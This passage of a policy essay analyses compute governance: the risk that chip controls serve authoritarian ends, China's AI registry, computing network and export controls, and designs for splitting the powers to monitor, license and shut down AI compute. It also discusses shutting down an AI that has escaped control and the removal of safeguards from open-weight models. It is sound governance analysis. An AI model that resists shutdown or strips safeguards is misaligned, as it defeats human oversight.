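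That is irregular, and it moved the drafting closer to the president, who chairs the National Security Council. But all three bodies belong to the executive branch, and BIS itself disclosed the arrangement. The White House may just have wanted a stricter rule than BIS would have written. The episode is weak evidence of abuse, but it shows that a president can bypass an agency's specialists without asking Congress.

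### Would strict control of chips be worse than the danger?

Some people who want to slow AI down propose controlling the world's supply of AI chips. Their critics fear that such a regime could lead to lasting authoritarian rule, which in the worst case would be permanent and might be no better than extinction. Inspectors would need access to data centres everywhere to find hidden projects, and whoever directed them could decide who may use one of the world's most important resources. A leader who captured the regime could shut out his opponents and use AI to make himself almost impossible to remove. This is more worrying if democracies are already weakening when the regime starts.

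AI chips are general-purpose tools, so an authority that wants to stop only their dangerous uses has to know a lot about what people do with them. Supporters of compute governance often compare the chips to uranium, which governments already control, but the comparison is poor because a government can make sure that uranium goes only to power stations without watching anyone who uses the electricity. A chip that could privately check for dangerous uses would help, but nobody has shown that one can be made tamper-proof.

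The critics' argument doesn't count against every kind of compute governance. The 2024 US reporting proposal would have covered at most 15 companies and given officials no power to refuse a training run. Export controls and customer checks cover more people, but they are much narrower than a worldwide regime, and some critics of such a regime accept them.

Controls meant to prevent misuse may not stay narrow. As training methods improve, the authority would have to control smaller and smaller clusters, and within a few years it might be inspecting small businesses. A system that only watches the largest developers can avoid this.

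A strict regime is also harder to justify if alignment is easy. Suppose, for illustration, that it adds five percentage points to the chance of lasting tyranny, and that tyranny is as bad as any other catastrophe. If alignment is hard, the regime might cut the chance of disaster from 20% to 5%, for a net gain of 10 points. If alignment is easy, it might cut the chance of catastrophic misuse from 2% to 1%, for a net loss of 4 points. If p is the probability that alignment is hard, the regime is worth having when 10p > 4(1 − p), or when p is above about 29%.

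Similar numbers would move that break-even point, but the regime would still be a bet that alignment is hard, and it would make matters worse if alignment is easy. Five points may also be too low if alignment is easy, because the ruler's AI systems would then reliably obey him.

### One national project or several companies?

A single national AI project would give a government the best models as well as the chips. Supporters argue that one project would be easier to protect from theft, would end the race that tempts companies to cut corners on safety, and would answer to elected officials instead of executives.

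Forethought considers the risk of an AI-enabled coup significantly higher if there is only one leading project. No rival would have AI good enough to expose a plot or defend against it, and the project's lead could grow quickly once AI was doing the research. Forethought therefore advises governments to avoid centralising development unless that is necessary to reduce other risks.

If alignment is easy, the case for centralising is weaker, because a race is most dangerous when it leaves too little time for alignment. Centralising could still help prevent theft, but better security delays followers less if they can catch up within months anyway. Public accountability is an advantage over a private monopoly, as long as the elected officials aren't the ones trying to entrench themselves.

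However, having several companies doesn't stop a government from getting the AI it wants. Suppose each company has a 50% chance of refusing an improper demand. With one company, the government fails half the time, but with five that decide independently, the chance that at least one agrees is 1 − 0.5⁵, or about 97%. Hegseth told Anthropic that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns, and OpenAI announced a deal with the Pentagon within hours of the break.

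A president is much less likely to gain a monopoly on the best AI if several companies have it than if only one does. Suppose he needs five companies to cooperate, and each has a 50% chance of doing so. If they decide independently, his chance of getting all five is 0.5⁵, or about 3%. Any company that refuses can go on serving courts, newspapers and state governments. But if one office licenses all their chips, the president can make the same threat to all five at once. They may then all give in together, and the chance of a monopoly could be almost as high as with a single company.

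## What does China show about compute control that serves the state?

China is the obvious place to look for evidence that control of compute helps a government entrench itself, because it has a government that voters can't remove, strict rules on AI output and a national plan for computing. It runs two separate systems that are easy to confuse. The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), which also censors the internet, keeps a registry of algorithms and AI services and regulates their output and behaviour. Economic ministries direct the building and use of data centres. The registry isn't a control on compute, because filing a chatbot with the CAC neither gives its developer chips nor limits how many it may use.

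### A registry for what AI says

The registry began with rules that took effect in March 2022 and cover recommendation algorithms, the software that decides what people see in a news feed or a shopping app. A provider has to file if its algorithm has "public opinion attributes" or "social mobilisation capabilities", which roughly means it could influence what many people think or bring them together to act. Within ten working days of launch, the provider must give the CAC details such as the type of algorithm, where it is used, and the company's own assessment of its risks. The rules require providers to promote mainstream values. They also include protections that a European regulator might have written, such as a right to switch off personalised recommendations.

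In August 2023 the government extended the filing requirement to generative AI that companies offer to the public in China. Providers must uphold "core socialist values", and their models must not produce content that incites subversion of state power or harms the country's image. The ban also covers less political content, such as discrimination and the promotion of terrorism. A provider that finds illegal output must stop it, correct the model and report to the authorities. The rules don't cover research models or internal company tools unless the public can use them.

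Developers also have to pass a security assessment. Under a technical standard from 2024, a developer had to check at least 4,000 samples of its training data, of which 96% had to be acceptable. It then asked the model 1,000 questions covering 31 kinds of risk, and at least 90% of the answers had to be acceptable. The model had to refuse at least 95% of the questions that it should refuse. It could refuse no more than 5% of a set of legitimate questions about subjects such as Chinese history and politics, so a developer couldn't pass by blocking every sensitive topic. A national standard with a similar approach replaced this one in November 2025.

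By 31 October 2026, companies had filed 1,245 generative AI services, according to the CAC's latest notice, *关于发布生成式人工智能服务已备案信息的公告（2026年9月至10月）* (2026). Local offices had registered another 955 applications that only call a filed model. At the end of 2025, the totals were 748 and 435, according to MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026). These counts overstate the number of independent developers. Beijing Daily's *Beijing Ranks First Nationwide in Both AI Model Registration Quantity* breaks down 201 models in Beijing by origin, and companies had made 109 of them by fine-tuning a model already on the register.

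The CAC can take down a service that hasn't filed, and app stores must check a service's compliance before listing it, according to Chambers' *Cybersecurity 2026*. Prosecutors have brought a criminal case against the founder of Alien Chat, an AI companion service, over pornographic output. Large companies often act before anyone orders them to. Before new rules on humanlike AI took effect on 15 July 2026, ByteDance and Alibaba announced that they would switch off the feature in Doubao and Qwen that let users create their own AI characters. Tencent had already removed a similar feature, and its users protested about losing their chat histories (China Money Network's *China's New AI Regulations Prompt Doubao and Qwen Shutdowns* (2026)).

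The content rules seem to affect the models' answers. In September 2025 CAISI, the US government's AI testing centre, found that DeepSeek's models repeated misleading Communist Party narratives about four times as often as the American models it compared them with. CAISI belongs to a rival government, but one would expect this result from rules that require such answers.

This kind of control would work better if alignment were easy. A test that tolerates one bad answer in ten makes sense when models are unreliable. A model that reliably did what its developer intended could apply the censors' wishes in every conversation, even to arguments nobody had thought to ban, and the state wouldn't need to control any chips.

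### The national computing network

Demand for data centres is highest in China's eastern cities, but land and electricity are cheaper in the west. In 2022 the government therefore launched "East Data, West Computing", a plan to move suitable work west and concentrate new data centres in chosen regions. Work that can tolerate short delays, such as training a model, is best suited to distant data centres.

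The plan has since grown into a national integrated computing network with eight hubs and ten clusters. In April 2026 the leadership ranked it alongside water, electricity and other basic infrastructure, according to Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026). Xinhua is a state news agency, so its account is reliable on what the government intends but less so on how well the network works.

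Official totals for "intelligent computing" are in EFLOPS, or 10¹⁸ operations per second. One EFLOPS is about the peak speed of 1,000 H100s. The 2025 total comes from Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026), and the other two from China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026).

| Date | Official total or target | Rough equivalent in H100s |
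|---|---|---|
| End of 2025 | 1,590 EFLOPS | 1.6 million |
| June 2026 | 2,185 EFLOPS | 2.2 million |
| Target for 2030 | 9,800 EFLOPS | 9.8 million |

The 2025 total is about 50% higher than Epoch AI's estimates imply for Chinese companies. Officials may count older chips, or smuggled ones that Epoch AI leaves out. China would need to expand capacity by only about 40% a year to reach its target by the end of 2030. Capacity grew 177% in the year to June 2026, and at that pace China would pass the target around the end of 2027. Planners therefore seem to treat the target as a minimum rather than a limit.

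Parts of the network could be used for control. China Daily reports that the industry ministry now claims that monitoring of computing is coordinated across the country. A national service platform is connecting systems in 31 provincial-level regions and has collected billions of monitoring records, according to Xinhua. The stated aim is to match spare machines with customers, which requires knowing how busy a machine is but not what it is computing. Still, the government could build on these connections to find out who is using large amounts of compute, and no independent court in China would stop it.

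### Vouchers, idle machines and home-grown chips

City governments also subsidise compute, often with vouchers that cover part of a company's rental bill. Shenzhen announced in late 2024 that it would spend up to 500 million yuan a year on these vouchers. They would normally cover up to half the cost of renting compute to train large models, with a limit of 10 million yuan per recipient. A company could therefore get half off a contract worth up to 20 million yuan, or about $3 million. At $3 per H100-hour and 40% utilisation, $3 million would buy about 1.4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, a quarter of what Epoch AI estimates Kimi K2.5 took to train.

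That is a lot of help for a start-up, and a city could in principle give it only to companies it trusted politically. But the largest developers can manage without it. Vouchers are also a poor way to discipline companies because many cities sponsor them, so a company that one city turns down can apply to another.

Much of this spending has come from local rivalry. In July 2025 Xi Jinping publicly asked whether every province needed to develop AI, computing power and electric cars. A few months earlier, Chinese media had reported that up to 80% of new computing capacity was unused. That figure is old and may describe the worst of a building boom, but waste was still a concern in September 2026. According to China Daily, He Baohong, the chief engineer of a state research academy, told a conference that policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether companies could find and use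 them.

Idle machines are evidence that the state doesn't ration compute tightly, but they don't show that it couldn't, because a country can have too many weak or badly placed chips and too few good ones. The government's leverage is mainly over the good chips, and it does intervene there. Tan writes that Beijing has required technology companies to use more domestic chips. According to press reports, the CAC told ByteDance, Alibaba and others in September 2025 to stop testing and ordering an Nvidia chip made for the Chinese market. Later that year, officials reportedly told state-funded data centres to use only domestic chips in new projects.

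The September order is the clearest example of overlap between the two systems, because the agency that polices the output of ByteDance's chatbot also decided which chips the company could buy. But the order looks more like industrial policy than political punishment, because it went to several of the largest companies at once and Chinese chip makers needed customers.

### Does it add up to political control?

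There is no publicly known case of officials cutting off a developer's compute because its model produced output they objected to, or giving a company scarce chips in return for political help. Such a case would be stronger evidence. A secretive government could hide one, so the lack of known cases doesn't prove restraint, but officials also have little need to use compute this way. In July 2021 the CAC had Didi, a ride-hailing company, removed from app stores days after it sold shares in New York against the regulator's wishes. An order like that works almost immediately and doesn't leave expensive chips idle.

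Chinese companies have also been able to avoid any domestic rationing by using compute abroad. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in South-East Asia, according to Tan. If China fully controlled its companies' compute, it would hardly have let its two best-known AI developers depend on machines in other countries.

American limits on remote access may make it much harder for Chinese developers to rent good chips abroad. They would then depend more on domestic chips and on the officials who influence who gets them. A policy meant to reduce the Chinese state's access to AI could therefore increase its control over Chinese companies.

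However, renting chips abroad never took those companies beyond Beijing's reach, and even moving abroad may not. Manus, a start-up that makes AI agents, moved its headquarters and core staff from China to Singapore in 2025. Meta agreed to buy it that December for at least $2 billion. Chinese ministries opened an investigation within two weeks and prohibited the purchase in April 2026. In August, Manus said the deal was over. *跑不了了，中国“AI禁令”震动全球* (Rong, 2026), an analysis of China's export rules for a Chinese magazine, treats the case as an important reason for new controls on AI technology.

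### The October 2026 export controls

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries proposed adding 23 AI technologies to the list of technologies that companies may not export, or may export only with a licence. The additions cover large models, agents, computing clusters and information processing. Public comments closed on 15 November. Until the final list takes effect, companies must register before they sell a listed technology to a foreign buyer, license it for use abroad or come under foreign control (Ministry of Commerce, 2026).

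According to Rong, the core technology of a large model needs a licence if the model took at least 10²⁶ FLOP to train, has at least 2 trillion parameters or ranks among the world's ten most capable. The controls on computing clusters start at 10,000 AI chips and cover methods for connecting the chips, sharing work between them and keeping a training run going when some fail. A Chinese company would need a licence to sell a complete system of that size to a customer in the Middle East, or to hand over the source code of the system's management software.

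These controls cover know-how that leaves the country. They don't restrict who may use a large cluster inside China, so they add little to the government's power over domestic compute. They add more to its power over companies that want foreign investors or customers, because an official can delay a licence.

In CCTV News's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry's spokesperson gives misuse as one reason for the controls. Terrorists or hostile groups might use AI that writes and alters malicious software to attack critical infrastructure, and the draft would ban exports of that technology altogether. But foreigners could still use a restricted model through its developer's website, app or programming interface, which is all that most attackers need, so the draft is better suited to preventing another case like Manus than to preventing cyberattacks.

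It also exempts anything already public. Kimi K3 and Baidu's ERNIE 5.0 both have more than 2 trillion parameters, but Rong points out that only ERNIE 5.0 would face restrictions, because Baidu has kept it closed. The exemption gives a developer that wants to do business abroad a reason to publish its weights. The ministry promises automatic licences for open-source releases of technology that isn't public yet, so approval should come almost as soon as the company files.

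An automatic licence still requires the company to tell the government first, and the government could later stop granting it automatically. Chinese authorities have at least considered going further. Reuters reported in July 2026 that they had talked with companies such as Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai about limiting foreign access to the most advanced Chinese models, including unreleased ones, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026). Since many of the strongest open-weight models are Chinese, such a limit might slow the spread of dangerous capabilities more than any existing chip rule.

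### Has registration limited misuse?

Registration probably helps against misuse that is visible on Chinese platforms. An app has to display the name and filing number of its model, so the CAC knows which company to contact about a problem. Bird & Bird's *China TMT*, a law firm's bulletin, describes action in late 2025 against people who used AI to impersonate celebrities in live-stream sales, and against synthetic content without the required labels. It is unclear how much fraud this prevented. A regulator could also police labels without a registry, but it would have to find the companies first.

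China's controls have been weaker on hacking. The Zhuhai attacker whom Unit 42 tracked was in China and used the hosted service of DeepSeek, one of the country's best-known AI companies. Few cases could be more favourable to domestic regulation, yet the service's safeguards were minimal. The 2024 standard for security assessments helps to explain this. It mentioned malicious software and biological weapons as dangers that deserve attention, but left them out of the 31 risks that developers had to test for, eight of which concerned "core socialist values".

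A registry could test for hacking and weapons instead, so the failure doesn't count against registration in general. Open weights are a harder problem because the filing rules apply only to companies that offer a service to the public in China. Someone who downloads GLM-5.3 and runs it privately doesn't have to file, and neither do people outside China.

Once a model's weights are public, people can remove its political training just as they can remove other safeguards. DeepSeek released its R1 model in January 2025, and within a month the American company Perplexity published a version retrained to answer questions the original avoided. China's rules can't stop people from making uncensored chatbots this way, though they can keep them out of Chinese app stores.

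### What carries over to countries with independent courts?

China's government has nearly every tool available, but it has relied mostly on content rules and pressure on companies to control AI politically. It has used its computing policy mostly to build an industry. China's example can't show that compute governance turns a democracy into an autocracy, because the government controlled the press, the courts and much of the economy long before it had a policy on AI chips.

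Independent courts would make the biggest difference to the registry. An American law that required chatbots to uphold official values would almost certainly violate the First Amendment. In China a company can sue a government agency, but the courts answer to the Communist Party. When the CAC fined Didi about 8 billion yuan in 2022, the company publicly accepted the decision. Anthropic, by contrast, won a court order against the Pentagon's boycott within a month.

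Courts offer less protection against political favouritism in computing policy. A rule about who may buy 10,000 chips doesn't look like censorship, and a judge will seldom order a government to subsidise someone. A rejected company would have to prove that officials turned it down for its politics rather than for one of the many technical reasons they could give. Protection is weakest in export licensing, because the United States already exempts most of those decisions from ordinary court review. China's use of licences and investment reviews to keep companies in line is therefore more relevant to America than its censorship is.

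The shutdowns at Doubao and Qwen could happen in a democracy too. Both companies decided to act before the new rules took effect, without waiting to see how strictly the CAC would apply them. A judge can help only a company that is willing to sue, and a developer that needs next year's chips may prefer to give officials what they want.

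## How can authority over compute be divided to prevent abuse?

An official who can cut off a developer's chips may never have to, because the threat is usually enough to make the developer comply. The threat is much weaker if the official needs the agreement of people who don't answer to the same boss, and it disappears if nobody has the power to cut off the chips.

### Seeing, deciding and switching off

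Proposals for governing compute often combine three powers: seeing who has compute, deciding who may use it, and switching it off. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues, 2025) proposes a "Compute Pause Button" that would track chips and users, restrict access to compute and enforce the rules worldwide. The paper calls for independent checks on compliance, but anyone who captured the whole regime would know where the large clusters were and could shut them down.

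Abuse of the power to monitor compute generally does the least damage, abuse of the power to refuse new chips does more, and abuse of the power to switch chips off does the most. An official who misuses a register of clusters can leak trade secrets or pick out companies to pressure, but the chips keep running. A company that is refused new chips falls behind as its rivals expand, but it can keep using the chips it has and has time to go to court. Switching off a company's chips immediately stops its work, along with that of any hospital or newspaper that relies on its models. The company cannot recover the lost time even if a judge later gives the chips back.

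A government that could see everything people do on their chips would be more dangerous than one that could only delay a few licences.

Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, argue that verification alone adds little to a government's power, because chip owners know what they are verifying and can refuse an illegal request. Owners would find it much harder to refuse an office that also issues their licences, which is a good reason to assign verification and licensing to separate offices.

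Petrie and colleagues point out that if a chip needs an unexpired licence to work at all, whoever renews the licence can shut the chip down by not renewing it. They contrast this with a rule that applies to every chip equally, which is harder to use against one company.

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) review six ways for states to check one another's compliance with AI rules, from security features in chips to whistleblowers and spies. They warn that these methods need guardrails, because careless verification could "centralize information and power". They would limit verification to projects that use thousands of AI chips for months, and would require several parties to approve any enforcement.

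They also describe a way to give inspectors "visibility but not veto power". Chips would need regular licences to keep working. A known set of the inspected country's own chips would issue the licences, and the inspectors would monitor all communication with them. The inspectors would learn of every licence but couldn't refuse one. Someone might still sabotage the issuing chips, so the country would need backups in secure places.

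### Five safeguards and three abusers

Sastry and colleagues propose five safeguards for compute governance. The table shows how well each would work against a private abuser (such as a cloud company that spies on a competitor), a head of government who wants to punish an opponent, and an agency that serves the interests of the largest developers.

| Safeguard | Private abuser | Head of government | Captured agency |
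|---|---|---|---|
| Exclude small-scale and non-AI compute | Protects small customers, but not large rivals | Protects most citizens, but not large developers | Protects small newcomers if the law fixes the threshold |
| Protect private data | Leaves less to steal | Hides some targets, but doesn't prevent a shut-off | Keeps trade secrets from incumbents |
| Use advance controls only where later penalties aren't enough | Little effect | Removes minor excuses, but he can allege a catastrophe | Rules out many needless licences |
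| Review thresholds and methods at least yearly | Little effect | Little effect if he appoints the reviewers | Can backfire if the agency moves the threshold to suit incumbents |
| Write limits and procedures into law | Whistleblowers and courts help | Courts help most | Courts, public comment and consumer advocates help |

Excluding small-scale compute from regulation protects the most people. Sastry and colleagues estimate that data-centre AI chips made up fewer than one in 400,000 of all chips produced in 2022. But a president who wants to entrench himself mainly needs the few companies that own or rent those chips, and the rules still cover them.

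The yearly review is awkward because thresholds do go out of date. A legislature could let the agency move a threshold only within a set range and require a new vote for any change beyond it.

Sastry and colleagues suggest procedural safeguards, including public comment on draft rules, protection for whistleblowers, inspectors general, advisory boards, public reports and judicial review. Some of these would constrain a head of government much more than others. In January 2025, President Trump dismissed more than a dozen inspectors general, who are watchdogs inside agencies, but he can't dismiss federal judges.

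### Four designs compared

| Design | Misuse it could prevent | Power it creates | Who could abuse it | Check that would catch the abuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Register of large clusters | Hidden fleets of agents, if someone acts on the record | Seeing | An official who leaks data or picks targets for pressure | An inspector outside the agency who reviews who opened which records |
| Customer checks above a usage line | Very large rented jobs under a false name | Seeing, and some deciding | A cloud company that refuses a rival | Appeal to a regulator, then a court |
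| Licences for large training runs | Training a dangerous model without testing it | Deciding | A captured agency that delays newcomers, or a president who rewards allies | Deadlines, written reasons and court review |
| Remote shut-off | A large attack already under way | Switching off | A president, or a thief who steals the codes | A judge's approval before the order, and separate holders for the codes |

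The power to keep the register is the least dangerous of the three, but it can't stop misuse on its own. A sensible compromise is to let one agency keep the register and require it to ask a different body to act. This would be slower, but it would prevent any one official from both finding a target and punishing it.

Sastry and colleagues propose that government rules decide which customers get access to compute and that cloud companies check customers against those rules, because a cloud company profits from granting too much access. This division also makes it harder for a company to use safety as a pretext for refusing a competitor.

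Cloud companies can already cut off their customers' access, and developers can switch off their own models. *The Law of Stop* (2026) compares laws and standards by who has authority to halt an AI system, and some of them leave that decision to the organisation itself. A government shut-off would therefore give the state a power that companies already hold. Sastry and colleagues noted in 2024 that compute providers didn't seem to be using their position for political ends.

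*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) adds that central control over access could let officials suppress academic and open-source research. University groups would find it hard to fight a refused licence, because few can afford a long lawsuit. A rule that lets applicants go ahead if the agency doesn't answer within, say, 30 days works better for them than a right to sue.

### Approval by several bodies

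Suppose each reviewing body approves 90% of justified shut-off orders and 20% of abusive ones. If two bodies must approve an order and they judge independently, 81% of justified orders get through and only 4% of abusive ones. With five bodies, the figures are 59% and 0.03%. Most of the reduction in abusive orders therefore comes from requiring a second approval, and further approvals mainly block justified orders.

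The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), which Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran introduced in July, would let the Department of Homeland Security order a developer to limit or shut down a model in certain emergencies. A company that disobeyed could be fined up to $20 million a day, according to Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026). Lieu wants Congress to pass the bill before new members take their seats in January, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026).

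The department would act in consultation with the Commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence, according to the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026), but consultation doesn't require their consent. Even if all three officials had to sign, their approvals wouldn't be independent because the president can dismiss each of them, so abusive orders would get through about as often as with one signature.

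### Courts and legislatures

A judge is the most useful second approver because the president can't remove her. But she has to rule before the shut-off, or at least within hours of it, and hear from the company as well as the agency, because a judge who sees only the agency's secret evidence has little basis for refusing. Courts also vary in how much they defer to the executive on national security, as Anthropic's two lawsuits against the Pentagon showed.

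People who want a fast shut-off worry that courts are slow. *Pulling the Plug on Rogue AI* (Colgan, Bradley and colleagues, 2026) finds that US officials couldn't swiftly and lawfully cut the electricity to an AI that had escaped control. If companies wouldn't act voluntarily, officials would realistically have to go through the courts. The report adds that current proposals concentrate on who should decide on a shutdown and neglect how to carry it out. In two recent events, backup power kept data centres running after they lost their grid connection.

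Intervening quickly matters less if alignment is easy, because an aligned AI stops when its operator tells it to, and a judge can order the operator to do so. Colgan and colleagues separate misuse from loss of control partly because, in cases of misuse, the AI has an owner whom the authorities can order to act. If the operator is the attacker and ignores the judge's order, the judge can order the data centre to disconnect him.

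Reporting an order to the legislature gives the government's opponents a chance to hold hearings, change the law or cut the agency's budget, though it doesn't stop the order. The reports should go to members of every party, because a president's allies might keep them quiet. The Kill Switch Act would also make developers tell affected users about a shut-off where practicable, which would make a secret shut-off much harder. Homeland Security would then audit whether the company had obeyed, but a court or an inspector outside the department would have to judge whether the order was justified.

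### Expiry dates, thresholds and published totals

A law meant to prevent abuse of authority over compute should make restrictions expire and let permissions continue. If a shut-off order lapses after 14 days, the government has to justify it again. But if chips need a new permission every 14 days, the government gains power over their owner, because it can punish the owner by not answering a request.

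Aarne and Petrie's plan for international rules on chips shows how hard it is to divide authority over compute. Chips would lock without regular updates, so a country could refuse to sign the next update until the others met its demands.

They suggest letting a majority of countries extend the old rules. Another option, which they compare to a bill of rights, is to permanently allow any computation on a small enough cluster. This would protect ordinary users even if the countries never agreed again, but they expect it to be very hard to build into early versions.

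Narrow thresholds give officials fewer excuses to use a power. According to TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, the incidents that would trigger the Kill Switch Act include loss of control and unintended conduct that causes at least 10 deaths or $100 million in damage. A president couldn't easily claim that a company's criticism of him was such an incident. But a cybersecurity agency within Homeland Security would write the detailed rules on which companies, models and incidents count, so the department could widen its own power. The threshold would be safer if Congress set all of it in the law.

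These triggers are also poorly suited to a world where alignment is easy. If a criminal tells an obedient AI to attack a hospital, its conduct is what he intended. Adding deliberate misuse as a trigger would make the bill more useful in that world, but it would also require officials to judge what people meant to do, which leaves more room for political bias.

Published aggregate figures can show that an agency is acting arbitrarily without revealing any company's plans, but they work poorly when there are few companies. Suppose 15 developers apply for licences, and the three that have annoyed the president wait 90 days while the rest wait 30. The average is 42 days, which looks unremarkable. Publishing each company's wait would reveal the pattern, though it might also tell competitors when a new model was coming. Delaying publication by six months would remove most of that risk.

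### Sharing control between countries

Sastry and colleagues discuss a "start switch" for the riskiest training runs, under which chips would begin work only after several parties had approved the run. Nuclear weapons have similar locks, which need more than one authorised person to release them. The switch would make it hard for anyone to start a dangerous run alone, but it would also give each party a veto over everyone else's technology.

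Aarne and Petrie describe the reverse arrangement for licences that keep chips running. A licence from any one of several major states would be enough, so nobody's chips would stop unless all of those states refused.

If several states share authority over compute, letting any one of them license a project protects best against political abuse but worst against misuse. Suppose there are five states, and each has a 10% chance of refusing a harmless project for political reasons. If they decide independently and all must approve, 41% of harmless projects fail. If one approval is enough, only 0.001% do. But if each state also has a 10% chance of licensing a dangerous project, that project goes ahead 41% of the time under the one-approval rule.

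International control also protects countries from one another better than it protects citizens from their own government. A foreign licence might keep an opposition newspaper's chips working, but the police could still unplug them.

Gomes recommends an institution that works somewhat like the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). The IAEA is a good model for separating powers because it inspects nuclear sites and reports what it finds, but leaves punishment to governments and the UN Security Council. The weakness is that any permanent member of the Council can veto a punishment.

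Without such cooperation, a national off-switch does little against foreign misuse. In September 2026 members of Britain's House of Lords called for emergency powers to shut down dangerous AI, as Kelly (2026) reports in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*. The government refused, arguing that blocking AI systems in Britain would achieve little if they remained available elsewhere, according to Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026). By the same reasoning, the emergency powers would have given ministers more control over British companies than over foreign attackers.

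### A shut-off order, step by step

Suppose a developer rents a million H100s, and an agency suspects that one of the developer's customers is using 100,000 of them to run a million hacking agents. A hypothetical law sets out three steps.

1. The agency applies to a court. It names the jobs it wants to stop, gives evidence of harm above a fixed threshold, and explains why asking the developer wasn't enough.
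2. A judge hears the developer within 48 hours and approves, narrows or refuses the order, which lasts at most 14 days.
3. Within 24 hours of the ruling, the agency sends the application and the ruling to a legislative committee that includes the opposition.

Stopping 100,000 chips at $3 per chip-hour costs $7.2 million a day, or about $100 million over 14 days, which is a reasonable price for ending a huge attack.

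Now suppose there is no attack, and the president wants to punish the developer for refusing to help with surveillance. The head of the agency may sign a false application to keep his position. The judge can ask which computing jobs are doing harm, and the developer can produce its own records. The committee can't block the order, but the agency knows that the president's opponents will read the evidence. The plan will probably fail at the judge's review, unless the judge is very deferential.

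An emergency exception could undo all this. Suppose the law also lets the agency immediately cut off all of a developer's compute if it believes waiting would be dangerous, provided it goes to court within seven days. American surveillance law similarly lets the attorney general approve urgent surveillance, provided he or she applies to a court within a week. But a week without chips would cost this developer $504 million.

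The agency could also lift the order on the sixth day. A judge might then dismiss the case because there was no longer an order to stop, and the agency could issue a new one the following week. The committee would not be told, since it is notified only after a ruling. Most likely the agency would never use the exception and would only mention it by phone.

A safer exception would cover only the named jobs and last 24 hours, with a judge on call to extend it. The committee would get notice when the agency issued the order. The agency couldn't issue a second emergency order on the same facts, and the data centre would have to reconnect the chips after 24 hours unless a judge had signed an extension. The developer could also sue for its losses, so the case could continue after the order ended. A false emergency would then cost the developer $7.2 million instead of $504 million.

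These limits would rarely let a real attacker escape. Someone running a million agents needs a large data centre and can't quickly move to another one. A hacker who needs only one server can move, but a shut-off power aimed at large clusters wouldn't cover that server even without these limits.
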